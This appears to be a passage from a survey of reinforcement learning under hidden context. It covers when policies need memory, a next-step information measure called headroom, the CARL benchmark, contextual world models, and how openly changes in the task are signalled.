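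*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* gives an example in which the state changes according to x′ = a·x + u + noise, where a is 1.1 or −1.1. If the noise and the actions are symmetric around zero, x contains no information about the sign of a. Yet the sign affects what happens next. At x = 1 and u = 0, the expected next state is 1.1 if a is positive and −1.1 if it is negative. No rule that sets u to a fixed multiple of x stabilizes both systems, but setting u to −0.21 times the previous state does. This controller needs memory, but it doesn't need to infer the sign of a. Without control, both systems multiply the state by 1.21 over two steps, so the same correction works for both.

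The controller's action u also carries information about the previous state. If x has the same sign as the state before it, a is probably 1.1, so a model that receives x and u can often infer a. Headroom measured on this controller's data would therefore be lower than with random actions, even though the controller needs memory to work.

Headroom also covers only the next step. For the carts with g/m ratios of 1.0 and 1.2, knowing which cart it is improves a prediction of the velocity change after one push of u = 1 by about 0.02 nats. It improves a prediction of the total change after 100 such pushes by about 0.63 nats. A model used for long-range planning may therefore need a context that hardly matters for predicting the next step.

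Smirnov and colleagues could calculate headroom because they knew the context of every episode and the exact transition probabilities. On a real robot, those probabilities would have to come from a learned model, and the model's errors would affect the calculated headroom.

### When the policy needs to know

Knowing a context can improve prediction without helping control, as with the pole's mass in the balancing task of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy needs memory to separate two environments when near-optimal behaviour leads to the same state in both and the environments share no good action there. An agent that performs well enough in both must then have a different distribution of memory contents in that state for each environment. The theorem would not apply if the state always differed between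 the two environments, because the agent could tell them apart from the state alone.

For the cart that may be wired backwards, the correct push earned 10 and the wrong one 2. Suppose the agent always reaches the state in question and there is no discounting, so later rewards count as much as earlier ones. If the agent loses at most 0.8 on average under each wiring, the theorem implies that the distributions of its memory contents under the two wirings are at least 0.8 apart in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

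### CARL and contextual world models

*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) introduces CARL, a benchmark library that adds adjustable contexts to familiar simulated tasks. Of its 145 adjustable quantities, 99% affect the dynamics. Benjamins and colleagues prove that a policy optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if it receives the context. They note an exception for observations that implicitly encode the context, but do not consider this a reliable way to avoid conflicts between contexts.

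Their experiments gave mixed results. Adding the true context to the observations helped a simulated walker learn faster and perform better when the viscosity of its surroundings varied. On a pendulum between 1 and 2.2 times the normal length, adding the context made no meaningful difference to average performance. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, an agent without the context did much better when they varied gravity and pole length together than when they varied pole length and the control interval. They suspect the effects of gravity and length cancel out.

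Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, used CARL's pendulum with a wider range, from 0.1 to 2 times the normal values. They compared a policy without context, a policy with the true value and several learned context estimators. These are the average returns, where higher (less negative) is better:

| Quantity varied | No context | Best learned estimator | True value |
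|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | −175 | −163 | −148 |
| Gravity | −355 | −305 | −280 |
| Length | −348 | −181 | −160 |

The best estimator gained 12 points when the mass varied and 167 when the length varied. But even using the true mass gained only 27 points, compared with 188 for the true length. With the wider range, length was a much better test of context inference than in the earlier experiment, although the training procedures also differed.

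They also trained a robot arm to push a box. When only the box's mass and friction varied, giving the policy their true values hardly changed the average return in simulation (−286 compared with −287 without them). When the centre of mass varied too, giving the policy the true values raised the success rate from 68% to 95%. Yet on the real robot, even when only mass and friction varied, a policy with an encoder trained to predict the next state succeeded in 78% of trials, compared with 69% for a policy without context. This difference is uncertain because each method had only three training runs. If it is real, the encoder may have helped by compensating for errors in the simulator.

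In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) built a contextual recurrent state-space model from DreamerV3. It receives the true context and uses it throughout the world model. They tested it on two CARL tasks, scoring each agent from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for an expert. In the pole-balancing task with direct measurements, an agent trained with a single pole length scored 0.995 on lengths outside the range used to train the others. We can therefore learn almost nothing about context inference by varying the length in this version of the task.

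With camera images, all three agents scored 1.0 within the training range. Outside it, the agent without the context scored 0.17, the one with the context appended to its observation scored 0.21, and the one with the contextual model scored 0.37. The pole's length is visible in the images, as Prasanna and colleagues point out, so the true value probably added little new information and more likely helped the model handle lengths it had never seen.

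In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) also recommend comparing agents with and without the hidden information, as these experiments do. They call an environment memory improvable if an agent does better with more information about the state, with everything else roughly equal. Many popular control tasks that hide positions or velocities fail this test. In some, a recurrent network with partial observations beat a memoryless one with the full state, so its advantage cannot have come only from recovering what was hidden.

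### How openly a change is announced

Benchmarks in which the context changes during the agent's lifetime also differ in how much evidence they provide. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of agents that adapt with fixed weights, sort such changes by how the agent can observe them:

- An explicit signal, such as an instruction or a task label, announces the change.
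- Rewards, transitions or observations reveal it after several interactions.
- The observations remain compatible with several explanations.
- The evidence arrives only after a long delay.
- The signals are unreliable or corrupted.

One paper argues that if a clean label announces every change, success mostly shows that the agent can follow the label. It proposes naming each test by what changes, how the change unfolds and how observable it is. For example, a test with hidden dynamics that recur would be named "dynamics/recurring/latent". The paper's minimum standard includes at least one test where the agent cannot rely on a task label and one where old evidence is harmful.

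Removing the label is not enough to make a task a test of memory. In Wind, the agent isn't told the wind direction, but its position gives it much of the same information. Smirnov and colleagues kept the wind constant within each episode, so this information never went out of date. If the wind switched from blowing east to blowing west halfway through, the agent would still be near the east wall, and a model that relied on position alone would predict the old wind until the agent had drifted back across the room. An agent that remembered its last few moves could detect the change much sooner.
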